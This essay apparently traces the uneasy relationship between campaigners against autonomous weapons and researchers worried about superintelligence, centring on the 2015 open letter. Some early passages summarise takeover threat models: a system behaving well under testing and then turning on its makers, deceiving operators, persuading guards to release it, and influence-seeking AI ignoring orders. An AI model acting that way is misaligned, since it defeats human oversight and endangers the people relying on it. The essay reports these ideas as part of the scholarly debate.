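Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger reversed the usual argument in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018). In Bostrom's scenario, the superintelligence has no equals when it decides to seize power. Turchin and Denkenberger expected an AI on its way to superintelligence to face rivals, including states and other AI systems. Such an AI would have reason to acquire weapons, for fighting or bargaining, even if its original goal was benevolent. They also thought that an AI developed inside a defence ministry might advance faster and end up with distorted values.

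In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described a gradual loss of control with no single superintelligence. Governments, police forces and armies hand over more of their work to AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence. Military leaders might eventually give an order that the machines ignore. In this scenario, it does matter how much of an army runs on software, because the AI doesn't have to invent a weapon.

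Interest in small armed drones has also returned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists drone swarms, new bioweapons and huge nuclear arsenals among the technologies that could raise the risk of global catastrophe. It adds that engineers can already build agile winged drones the size of a bumblebee.

### What they thought a weapons ban would miss

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined progress in military robots giving people false confidence. Driverless trucks crash, and a military drone fires at civilians. Some people demand tighter oversight and others want smarter machines, and the industry keeps growing. Military robots become more precise and cause less unintended damage, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a system that could become superintelligent, and it behaves perfectly. But a system clever enough to recognize the test has a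 reason to behave well until its release, whatever its real goal. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

If Arkin turned out to be right about later robots in his dispute with Sharkey, the law of war would be easier to obey, but on Bostrom's account people might also draw the wrong lesson about far more capable machines. In Bostrom's story, nobody would heed a final warning, partly because the predictions of "alarmists" about robots would have failed so often.

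He would also have had little faith in meaningful human control, a standard the campaigners had designed for weapons that could malfunction or kill the wrong people, not for a machine that could lie to its operators. He expected a superintelligence to hide its plans and perhaps to talk its guards into letting it out, so it could also deceive an operator who had to approve each of its actions.

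## Why did campaigners keep their distance from superintelligence?

Few campaigners worried about a machine clever enough to deceive its operators. The machines they studied had trouble telling a soldier from a farmer, and several scientists among them doubted that a runaway superintelligence was coming. They also had to convince diplomats that autonomous weapons were not science fiction. They won treaties by arguing from the law and the suffering of victims, and it was hard to make those arguments about a machine that nobody could yet describe.

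### Machines too stupid for the job

ArtsJournal introduced an interview with Sharkey by describing him as a former believer in AI who had come to see it as a "dangerous myth". He feared a future of unintelligent, unfeeling robots working as carers and soldiers.

He set out the military side of this fear in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, published in Scientific American in February 2020. He wrote that autonomous weapons are tanks, planes, ships and submarines controlled by computers, which make mistakes. A few dots or lines on a road sign can send a self-driving car into oncoming traffic, so an enemy might trick a weapon into mistaking a hot dog stand for a tank. Simple programs can also go wrong when they interact. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until an out-of-print book about flies, which usually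 sold for around $50, cost $23,698,655.93.

Sharkey's main example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning computer reported an American missile attack in 1983. Petrov did not trust the computer and correctly reported a false alarm. The satellite software had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile engines. Sharkey wrote that an autonomous system with the same inputs would have fired. This is true of a system that accepted the satellite data without question, but a better one might have rejected the data as Petrov did. Better software is less of an answer to Sharkey's other argument, that people need at least a minute to notice contradictory evidence and that armies want autonomous weapons because they expect war to be too fast for people to decide.

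Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who helped organise FLI's 2015 letter, made a similar case. When the philosopher Jai Galliott argued that sentient robots were the real worry, Walsh (2015) replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* that the case for a ban did not depend on sentience, and that "even stupid AI" in a killer robot would be very bad. In 2018 he wrote in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, "It is stupid AI that I fear currently." The Campaign also used the phrase "stupid AI" at the United Nations, according to Truthdig's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Warns U.N. of AI Threat*.

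Walsh did not think machines would stay stupid. His paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gave six arguments against an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever more intelligent machines. But as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy pointed out in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Walsh never denied that AI might surpass people. Walsh expected engineers to build robots that behave ethically one day, though he thought hackers would still be able to corrupt them. He also warned that one programmer could use thousands of weapons for mass killing. Better AI would weaken his complaint about stupid machines but make that kind of attack easier.

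Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, made the most general version of the argument in June 2016, though he was arguing against the fear of superintelligence and did not discuss the Campaign. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) denied that intelligence is a single scale that AI is gradually climbing. The chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess, and AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, needed a person to move its pieces. Bundy thought the danger came from people who saw a machine win at Go, assumed it must be clever in other ways, and trusted it with work it could not do. He thought such mistakes would kill individuals but not threaten humanity.

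Bundy made one exception, for a stupid machine in charge of weapons of mass destruction. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed a system that would detect Soviet missiles from space and destroy them with lasers within seconds, too fast for a human to make the decision. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had triggered earlier warning systems, but people had been there to stop any retaliation.

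AI progress since then has undermined much of Bundy's forecast. He expected AI to remain a collection of specialised systems, but as of 2026 a single model can write software, prove new theorems and discuss a medical case. The narrowness of AI is therefore no longer a good reason to ignore superintelligence.

Progress in AI has done less to resolve the worry about weapons. Skill at mathematics is poor evidence that a drone can recognise a surrendering soldier through smoke, especially when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Bundy's warning about misplaced trust also applies to software that only gives advice. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the Israeli military had used digital systems called Gospel and Lavender to inform its choice of targets in Gaza, though people still made the final decisions on specific attacks.

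### The Terminator image

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had already described the Campaign's trouble with science fiction in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014).

By 2007 journalists were comparing military robots to the Terminator. When ICRAC asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because of this hype. They expected people to dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears.

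They were right to expect it. When experts met in Geneva in May 2014, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots". Arkin accused the Campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Another expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Carpenter, who was there, found that no campaigner mentioned such films in the formal debate, and that the speakers who did were defending the weapons.

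The campaigners kept the name "killer robots" anyway, partly because the public understood it. The Campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, told Carpenter that it was best to deal with science fiction first and then talk about the real world. Campaigners talked to governments and military lawyers about "fully autonomous weapons", proportionality and distinction. Wareham said that they wrote "we're not talking about the Terminator" in their first press release and kept repeating it.

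Carpenter also tested whether *The Terminator* was frightening the public. In a national survey in May 2013, Americans gave their opinions of autonomous weapons. Half of them first answered questions about films they had seen, including *The Terminator*. Neither having seen the film nor being reminded of it made a significant difference to their opinions, and most opponents of the weapons gave moral reasons. Gubrud reported in IEEE Spectrum that respondents opposed the weapons by two to one, and that military personnel were among the most opposed. The Campaign therefore seems to have lost little public support by disowning the Terminator.

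Carpenter's research helps explain why a campaigner would not have wanted to mention superintelligence in Geneva, since it would have given opponents another reason to laugh. This is an inference, because the campaigners she described were distancing themselves from a film, not from Bostrom's book. Superintelligence researchers also disliked the film, but for a different reason. They were worried about intelligence and objected to its portrayal in a robot body, while the campaigners objected that the robot had a mind, unlike the weapons they were concerned about.

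Campaigners did not always keep to this rule. Wareham's May 2014 article on Human Rights Watch's website was titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". In *Beware the Killer Robots*, Walsh (2017) wrote that an arms race would end in something much like the future in *The Terminator*, though he was describing the result of a race between armies, not a rebellion by machines.

Campaigners could best answer the charge of science fiction by pointing to a weapon that already existed, but opponents could dispute the examples. Walsh cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on South Korea's border with the North. He said that in automatic mode it would find and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly surrendered. Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* quotes a 2010 report in Stars and Stripes, an American military newspaper,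 that people in a nearby command centre operated the guns. Both accounts may be true, since the army could have left the automatic mode switched off.

### Law, victims and dignity

The Campaign's method, which its members call humanitarian disarmament, was also a poor fit for superintelligence. In a guide for its supporters, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) argued that earlier treaties of this kind had reduced suffering "even without the signatures of all the major military powers". Walsh gave one reason this can work, which is that a ban makes a weapon shameful and so limits its use even where states have not ratified the treaty or have broken it. By his count, 46 million landmines had been destroyed since the ban on them.

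The method suits weapons that kill people a few at a time, such as landmines, because every army that gives them up makes some fields safer, whatever other armies do. But a single developer in a country outside the treaty might be able to build a dangerous superintelligence. The same problem arises with a war between great powers, because the countries most likely to fight it could stay out of the treaty.

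The Campaign's moral argument also drew its members' attention away from extinction. They argued that it is an affront to human dignity for a machine to decide that someone should die, and this objection applies even if only one person dies. Existential-risk researchers, by contrast, cared a great deal about how many people might die and whether humanity would recover.

When campaigners broadened their case, they added other harms to individuals. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that the weapons would rely on biased technology and harm marginalised groups most. Human Rights Watch expected police forces to use the weapons too, so its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) based its argument on human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war. This brought the campaigners closer to critics of bias in civilian AI, many of whom were suspicious of talk about extinction.

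Campaigners were willing to act against a future danger, and had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons before the weapons existed. But they could say roughly what these weapons were, which armies wanted them and who would be at risk. Superintelligence was much harder to define, and the people trying to build it mostly worked for companies. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute extended the idea of a ban to superintelligence, calling for a prohibition on its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

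### Two campaigners who spoke of survival

J. Mark Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, and a member of ICRAC, thought AI might threaten humanity's existence without becoming superintelligent. He was responding to Stephen Hawking, who had warned in December 2014 that AI would redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans.

Bishop gave three arguments that computers will never match the whole human mind:

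- Computers are not conscious. If running a program were enough to produce consciousness, he argued, then every object would be conscious, because one can match the steps of any particular run of a program to the changing physical states of a rock or a cup of tea.
- Computers do not understand. Here he relied on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined someone answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing a word of the language.
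- Computers lack mathematical insight. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truth unproved, which a mathematician can nevertheless see to be true.

Bishop concluded that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than the AI alone. He also concluded that a robot could not form goals of its own, and so would have no reason to subjugate people unless an engineer programmed it to.

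This does not answer the control problem, which can arise from a goal that the makers chose badly, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. Bishop's point about mathematics is also less convincing now, since AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Bishop's fear about weapons did not depend on these arguments. He worried about what he called "Artificial Stupidity", which might let two robot armies on the Korean border turn a minor incursion into a nuclear confrontation. In TechRadar's *Don't rage against the machine*, he said that deploying autonomous weapons carried "extremely serious dangers – perhaps existential". He had signed FLI's letter against the weapons but remained sceptical of what Hawking and Elon Musk, two of its best-known supporters, said about AI in general.

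Gubrud had reached a similar fear much earlier. In 1988 a US Navy air defence system mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. Gubrud thought human error was the deciding factor, but that the crew, under time pressure, had also relied too heavily on complex automated systems. He was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, which had asked him for ideas on controlling weapons based on nanotechnology. One of his first ideas was to ban machines from deciding to kill. He expected most people to agree with it, so he thought it could stop an arms race at a clear line. He recalled in IEEE Spectrum that when he proposed it, "people would mostly stare".

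In 2004 Gubrud and Altmann wrote that governments should prohibit "autonomous 'killer robots'", and at ICRAC's first conference in 2010 Gubrud proposed human control as a fundamental principle. He was worried about war, and his 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security was also one of the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", which superintelligence researchers later adopted.

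In 2016 Gubrud complained that the debate about autonomous weapons had focused on law and morality and neglected the danger of war itself. He thought people could argue endlessly about whether the weapons would kill more or fewer civilians if nothing else changed. But he expected other things to change, because the countries developing the weapons most vigorously had nuclear arms and were afraid of falling behind. Once fighting started, its speed and complexity could put it beyond human control, even if every machine followed its program. Gubrud did not think a ban would be a complete solution, but he and Altmann suggested a way to check compliance, in which weapons would carry cryptographic proof that an accountable person had controlled them.

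His complaint was partly fair. Sharkey had warned of arms races and accidental conflict at the Campaign's first conference, so these risks were already part of the debate. But the talks took place under the CCW, a humanitarian treaty, and Ruhl was still making much the same complaint in 2022.

### The extinction warnings of 2023

On 30 May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). One signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported the Campaign's main demand. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* quotes him as saying it "goes without saying" that lethal autonomous weapons should be banned.

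The Campaign does not appear to have published a reply, but one of its members, Amnesty International, criticised such warnings in general. On 1 November 2023, as the British government opened a summit on AI safety, Amnesty urged it not to be "led by speculation about the 'existential threats'" of AI. Damini Satija, who led Amnesty's work on algorithms, said the agenda favoured the technology industry. Amnesty contrasted the summit with the government's plan to use AI to detect benefit fraud, which it feared might discriminate.

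Other critics argued talk of extinction was a distraction. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for her work on racial bias in face recognition, said putting hypothetical harms first takes money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones. In AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she praised the Campaign for addressing lethal uses of AI without making the "hyperbolic jump" to sentient machines that destroy everyone.

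Volunteers who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures responded to the charge in TIME. They argued that present harms and future dangers have common causes, and that treating them as competing concerns makes those causes harder to address.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test of the charge. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated different risks.

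People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

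These results count against the idea that alarming headlines make the public forget about present harms. They are weaker evidence about Buolamwini's claim, which concerned money and lawmakers' attention. Five headlines cannot show what happens after years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether warnings about superintelligence make diplomats or donors less interested in autonomous weapons, the effect that would matter most to the Campaign.

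### What campaigners thought the researchers had missed

Walsh thought the researchers should worry about machines' autonomy rather than their intelligence. He told an AI conference in Canberra, according to CIO, that a very intelligent program may have hardly any effect on the world, while a drone with little intelligence can be almost fully autonomous. On this view, the danger depends mainly on what people allow a machine to do. A review of *Superintelligence* republished by Transcend Media Service made a related complaint, that the book offered little help with weapons such as the submarine-hunting drones the Pentagon was already developing.

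Superintelligence researchers could reply that a sufficiently intelligent system might gain powers that nobody gave it. Walsh's contrast is also less clear now that companies let their most capable models work on computers for hours with little supervision. But Walsh would have pointed out that people still decide to let them.

Gubrud thought films about evil machines had taught people to look for the threat in the wrong place. "In reality, the threat comes from within us," he wrote in IEEE Spectrum. A perfectly obedient weapon could still help start a war, because the governments that own such weapons fear one another.

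Bundy feared that attention to superhuman intelligence was hiding "this very real threat from sub-human intelligence". He argued that people trust a machine because they overestimate its abilities, which is the opposite of the mistake in Bostrom's treacherous turn, where underestimating a machine leads people to trust it.

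## What did the 2015 open letter join, and what did it leave apart?

Stuart Russell took superintelligence seriously, but he entered the debate about weapons because Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013, two months before the Campaign's launch, to ask for his support. Russell had studied AI for decades, had spent more than ten years on ways to verify the nuclear test ban treaty, and sat on one of the organisation's committees in California. Even so, the email puzzled him, he recalled in Issues in Science and Technology, because Human Rights Watch had always investigated atrocities committed by people, and now it was warning that a robot might shoot a child holding a toy gun. He replied that computer scientists could start with a professional code, something like "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

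When Russell addressed the CCW in April 2015, he had to explain what autonomy meant and how soon autonomous weapons could exist. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying 20 to 30 years, but his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Software in self-driving cars could already track people on video, and small quadcopters could fly in formation through a window. Russell thought a weapon was in some ways easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while an army could accept a weapon that worked 80 per cent of the time and send three to allow for failures.

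Members of his audience had different ideas of what they were discussing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) noted that some participants pictured missiles with better targeting and a wider search area, while others pictured machines with human-level cognition.

Russell doubted that moral arguments would move governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that tiny armed drones would be cheap weapons of mass destruction, and that powerful countries would be less safe once everyone could buy them. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but it did not please the Americans and the British, who Russell suspected wanted to keep their military lead. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), he also told the delegates that the prospect of autonomous weapons was starting to damage the reputation of AI research, and that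 several professional associations were moving towards a vote on the subject.

He left Geneva convinced that treaty supporters in the AI community needed "more than PowerPoint presentations". The open letter was his idea, according to GBH (2015), a public broadcaster in Boston. FLI helped organise the letter and posted it on its website, and Russell and Walsh presented it on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires.

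### What the signatories argued

The letter is 437 words long, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, which called it "more Facebook post than rallying cry". The full text, reproduced by Stop Killer Robots (2015), begins with a one-sentence definition of autonomous weapons. Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The letter excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades".

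The signatories then wrote that replacing soldiers with machines might reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but might also make going to war easier. They set that argument aside and said the "key question" was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. If any major military power pressed ahead, they thought a race was "virtually inevitable". Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive materials, so the signatories expected every significant army to mass-produce them, making them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories considered them ideal for assassinations, destabilising countries, subduing populations and killing the members of one ethnic group.

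The signatories next argued that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, just as most chemists have no interest in building chemical weapons. If others built AI weapons anyway, the public might turn against AI as a whole and lose its benefits. The signatories therefore asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The 2015 open letter used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the vagueness was deliberate because it left diplomats room to bargain over definitions, much as the Campaign's lawyers had planned in 2013. The word "offensive" was also deliberate. Russell explained that nobody was discussing a ban on smart anti-missile missiles, which kill no one. A researcher who refused to sign pointed out in The Conversation that this wording, unlike the Campaign's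 demand, seemed to leave defensive autonomous weapons acceptable. The two positions were closer on ship defences, which many campaigners were also willing to allow, than on weapons like the South Korean sentry gun, which defends a border by shooting people.

The letter does not mention superintelligence, AGI, human extinction or a machine with goals of its own. Every harm the signatories described is something people would do with obedient weapons. The letter also omits the Campaign's main arguments, which were about telling civilians from soldiers, who answers for an unlawful killing, and the dignity of the victim. The signatories based their case on the spread of cheap weapons, as Russell had in Geneva. He later called the campaigners' focus on accidental targeting a "strategic mistake", because it drew attention away from how these weapons would change war and the balance of power.

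The organisers do not seem to have explained why they left superintelligence out, but the worry about a backlash suggests a reason. People who feared that killer robots would give AI a bad name had little to gain from adding that AI might also wipe out humanity. Leaving superintelligence out also let people sign who disagreed about it, such as Walsh, who doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming, and Bishop, who thought that computers would never match the human mind.

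Some readers connected the two dangers anyway. George Dvorsky, who had signed the letter, wrote in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* that AI systems of "greater-than-human intelligence" might one day try to outwit each other in war while people could only watch. He took this to be the arms race that the signatories wanted to avoid. That may have been his own concern, but the letter does not describe such a war. Gubrud, another signatory, told Communications of the ACM that people should give up "James Bond cartoon fantasies" in which somebody takes over the world with a superweapon. He was speaking of small states and armed groups, not of a superintelligence, and he thought the main danger came from the great powers. He therefore disagreed with the letter's warning about terrorists and warlords, or at least with how much weight the letter gave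 it.

### Who signed

The Campaign welcomed the letter on the day it came out. Its *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (Stop Killer Robots, 2015) counted more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories. FLI kept the letter open for signature for years, so published totals differ widely. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) gave a count on the day after the launch, and Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reprinted the text with a somewhat later count. FLI's own page, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), still invites people to sign.

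| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **27 July 2015** | over 1,500 | not given | Communications of the ACM |
| **29 July 2015** | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| **Undated, soon after** | 2,274 | 12,904 | Portside |
| **15 January 2016** | 3,037 | over 17,000 | Stop Killer Robots |
| **2022** | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |
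| **Undated, highest total** | 34,378 in total | | Future of Life Institute |

The researchers' column is the better measure of support within the field. Anyone could sign as one of the other endorsers, though FLI filtered out spam and duplicates.

Several prominent people in existential-risk research signed the letter. Portside's list includes four of FLI's five founders: Tegmark, Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also lists as a signatory the philosopher Huw Price, who had founded the centre with Tallinn and others, and names Hawking, Musk and Russell as advisers to the centre. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI, also signed, as did Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues at DeepMind, whose founders wanted to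 build AGI.

The published selections of signatories do not include Bostrom, Yudkowsky or anyone identified with FHI or MIRI. Either man may still have signed, because the selections cover only a few dozen of the thousands of signatories and favour famous people. The existential-risk researchers whom the organisers and the press highlighted came from FLI and Cambridge.

The signatories from the Campaign's side include Goose of Human Rights Watch and Roff, Gubrud and Bishop of ICRAC. Roff and Russell had both spoken at the CCW meeting that April. For the first time, many people from both groups had signed the same demand.

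Musk and Hawking got most of the attention. Both had warned publicly about AI in general, and the article that launched the letter in The Conversation (2015) mentioned this. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* introduced Musk as a "noted AI doomsayer". The letter's argument against autonomous weapons was different from the reasons some signatories feared superintelligence, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that they were the same.

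### The objections

Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of IEEE Spectrum, had opposed a ban since 2012, when he responded to *Losing Humanity* within about a week with *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. In 2015 he also replied to the open letter, and Gizmodo and Vice both quoted his reply at length.

Ackerman thought a ban would fail because the technology has too many other uses. Companies want delivery quadcopters that fly further, carry more and need less supervision, and armies want the same things. He also argued that robots might fight more carefully than soldiers. Under rules of engagement, soldiers must already check whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it, and sensors could check these things too. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars, which would be worth using even if they were only 5 per cent safer than their owners. If armed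 robots could reduce casualties by some margin, people might even have a duty to develop them. Finally, he argued that weapons have made killing easier since people first threw rocks, and that the blame for killing belongs to the people who use the technology.

Arkin also called a ban premature (Georgia Tech, *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature*, 2015). He was "not averse" to one in principle but wanted research to continue.

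The claim about careful robots is a better answer to Human Rights Watch than to the letter, whose signatories had set aside the question of casualties. In his later account of the campaign, Russell replies that the claim assumes armies would use autonomous weapons just as they use drones now. If more people used them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as each weapon became more accurate. Ackerman's example of the rock has the same weakness, because it leaves out how many weapons one person can use. Russell feared that one person could send out a million drones.

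The futility argument is harder to dismiss, because it starts from the signatories' own premise. They wrote that the weapons would be cheap and need no special materials, and those same qualities would make a ban hard to enforce. Walsh replied that no arms company sells blinding lasers because they are banned. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly restrain manufacturers and the armies that buy from them, even if it didn't stop every workshop. That would be a smaller benefit than keeping the weapons from terrorists altogether. Russell himself expected that a treaty banning only small drones would create a black market.

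In October 2015 another critic, the former US Army officer Sam Wallace, called the letter "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark, Russell and Walsh wrote a joint response, which Tegmark (2015) announced in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, thanking Wallace for arguing in the open. The law professor Ian Kerr defended the ban, although he allowed that the point about a backlash might be self-serving. Kerr thought the important thing was that the signatories had changed the question from whether a ban would work to whether starting an arms race is wrong.

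The most detailed criticism came from two French computer scientists and an American philosopher, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They complained that the signatories had shortened the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, leaving out that someone activates it and may be able to override it. Without those details, a reader may imagine a machine that starts on its own and can't be stopped.

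Ganascia and colleagues also doubted the forecast of "years, not decades". Existing software could match a radar station or a tank against a stored signature, but could not tell whether civilians were nearby. If people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, no one can train a machine to do so from the same photographs. Ganascia's group expected such problems to delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely".

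They were probably right that a machine that understands a battlefield is hard to build, but wrong to think that armies would wait for one. Russell cites a UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, attacks he took to be autonomous. As he had told the diplomats, a weapon can be effective enough for an army to use long before it can comply with the law.

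### Money, principles and more letters

Besides hosting the letter, FLI gave research grants in 2015 to two of the scholars closest to the Campaign, Asaro and Roff, and Roff's grant supported her work with Moyes. An organisation founded to prevent human extinction thus helped pay for the campaigners' most careful account of their own standard. The exchange of ideas was more limited. Moyes's four elements of control are about attacks and the people who order them, and he did not ask what would happen if a machine resisted correction.

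Like the research agenda of 2015, the Asilomar principles cover autonomous weapons and superintelligence in one document but under different headings. FLI drew up the list of 23 principles after a conference in California in January 2017. Principle 18, the last in the part on ethics and values, is that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The next part, "Longer-term issues", covers superintelligence and includes principles on catastrophic risk and on AI that improves itself.

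Company founders wrote to the CCW in August 2017. The 116 signatories included Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, according to the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons*. The press release demanded a ban, but the founders asked only that governments "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". They warned of terror, despots and hackers. In the text that the Future of Life Institute published, they also wrote that war might be fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". None of these appeals came closer to the researchers' fear of losing control, though this warning fits Sharkey's worry about speed better than Bostrom's about goals. Bengio, who had founded one of the companies, repeated the 2015 concern that weapons could "hurt the further development of AI's good applications".

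Signing the 2015 open letter did not oblige anyone to do anything. Russell said that year that a person could consistently sign it and still work on AI weapons, for example to defend a country against an unprovoked attack by a larger enemy. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute published its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, whose signatories promised to take no part in developing such weapons. By Gizmodo's count, about 160 companies and 2,400 individuals signed. The pledge was close to the professional code that Russell had suggested to Human Rights Watch five years earlier. The organisations listed as signatories include Google DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had founded at Berkeley to work on the control problem. An institution devoted to superintelligence risk, and not just some of its staff, had therefore taken a public position on autonomous weapons.

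The pledge page directs readers to the Campaign's website. It is less clear whether FLI formally joined the coalition. In 2015 the Campaign treated the letter as welcome support from outside. But FLI worked for years on the same treaty as the Campaign and paid for *Slaughterbots*. In September 2026 it cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others. According to FLI, ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiating a treaty that November.

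The campaigners added the letter's argument to their own. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in August 2015, begins with discrimination, proportionality and the lack of anyone to hold responsible, then turns to the threat to global stability, an argument it credits to FLI's letter.

### Do the two fields publish together?

These links involve a few people, above all Russell and Tegmark. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether AI researchers in general work across such a divide. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and classified them by keywords. Papers with only safety terms counted as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and those with both as mixed. Mixed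 papers made up 9.5 per cent. Roytburg and Miller then classified the authors in the same way and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The share was significantly lower when they shuffled the labels at random, so chance does not explain it. But the figure seems to leave out mixed authors, those between safety and ethics, who made up 51 per cent of the people in the network. They also report that safety authors worked with other safety authors 73.5 per cent of the time, and ethics authors with other ethics authors 68.2 per cent of the time. These two rates combine to give 83.1 per cent if one ignores all links to mixed authors.

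Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled field labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers in any field have many co-authors. Among pairs with one author from each field, 16.9 per cent were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, against the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. The figure for pairs of ethics authors was slightly lower, at 15 per cent. The divide between the fields is real but narrower than the headline figure suggests.

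The divide between safety and ethics papers also differs somewhat from the one between the Campaign and the existential-risk institutes. The safety papers match the institutes' later work fairly well, but most of the ethics papers cover topics such as biased algorithms and privacy. Campaigners wrote for diplomats and law journals, which Roytburg and Miller did not cover, and the letter and the first grants came before 2020. Co-authorship would in any case miss the links that mattered most here, such as grants and shared signatures.

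Roytburg and Miller consulted surveys of each field and put "meaningful human control" and "human dignity" on the list of ethics keywords, and "loss of control", "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" on the safety list. The terms used to discuss autonomous weapons are therefore divided between the two lists. The 2015 letter uses both "AI arms race" and "meaningful human control", so it would count as a mixed text.

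In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics share more concerns than their disputes suggest, including transparency and weak governance. Their safety sample includes work from FHI, MIRI and the Cambridge centre, but their ethics papers come from two conferences, not from the disarmament community. They also describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups share a platform, divide up the work and never discuss how the parts affect each other.

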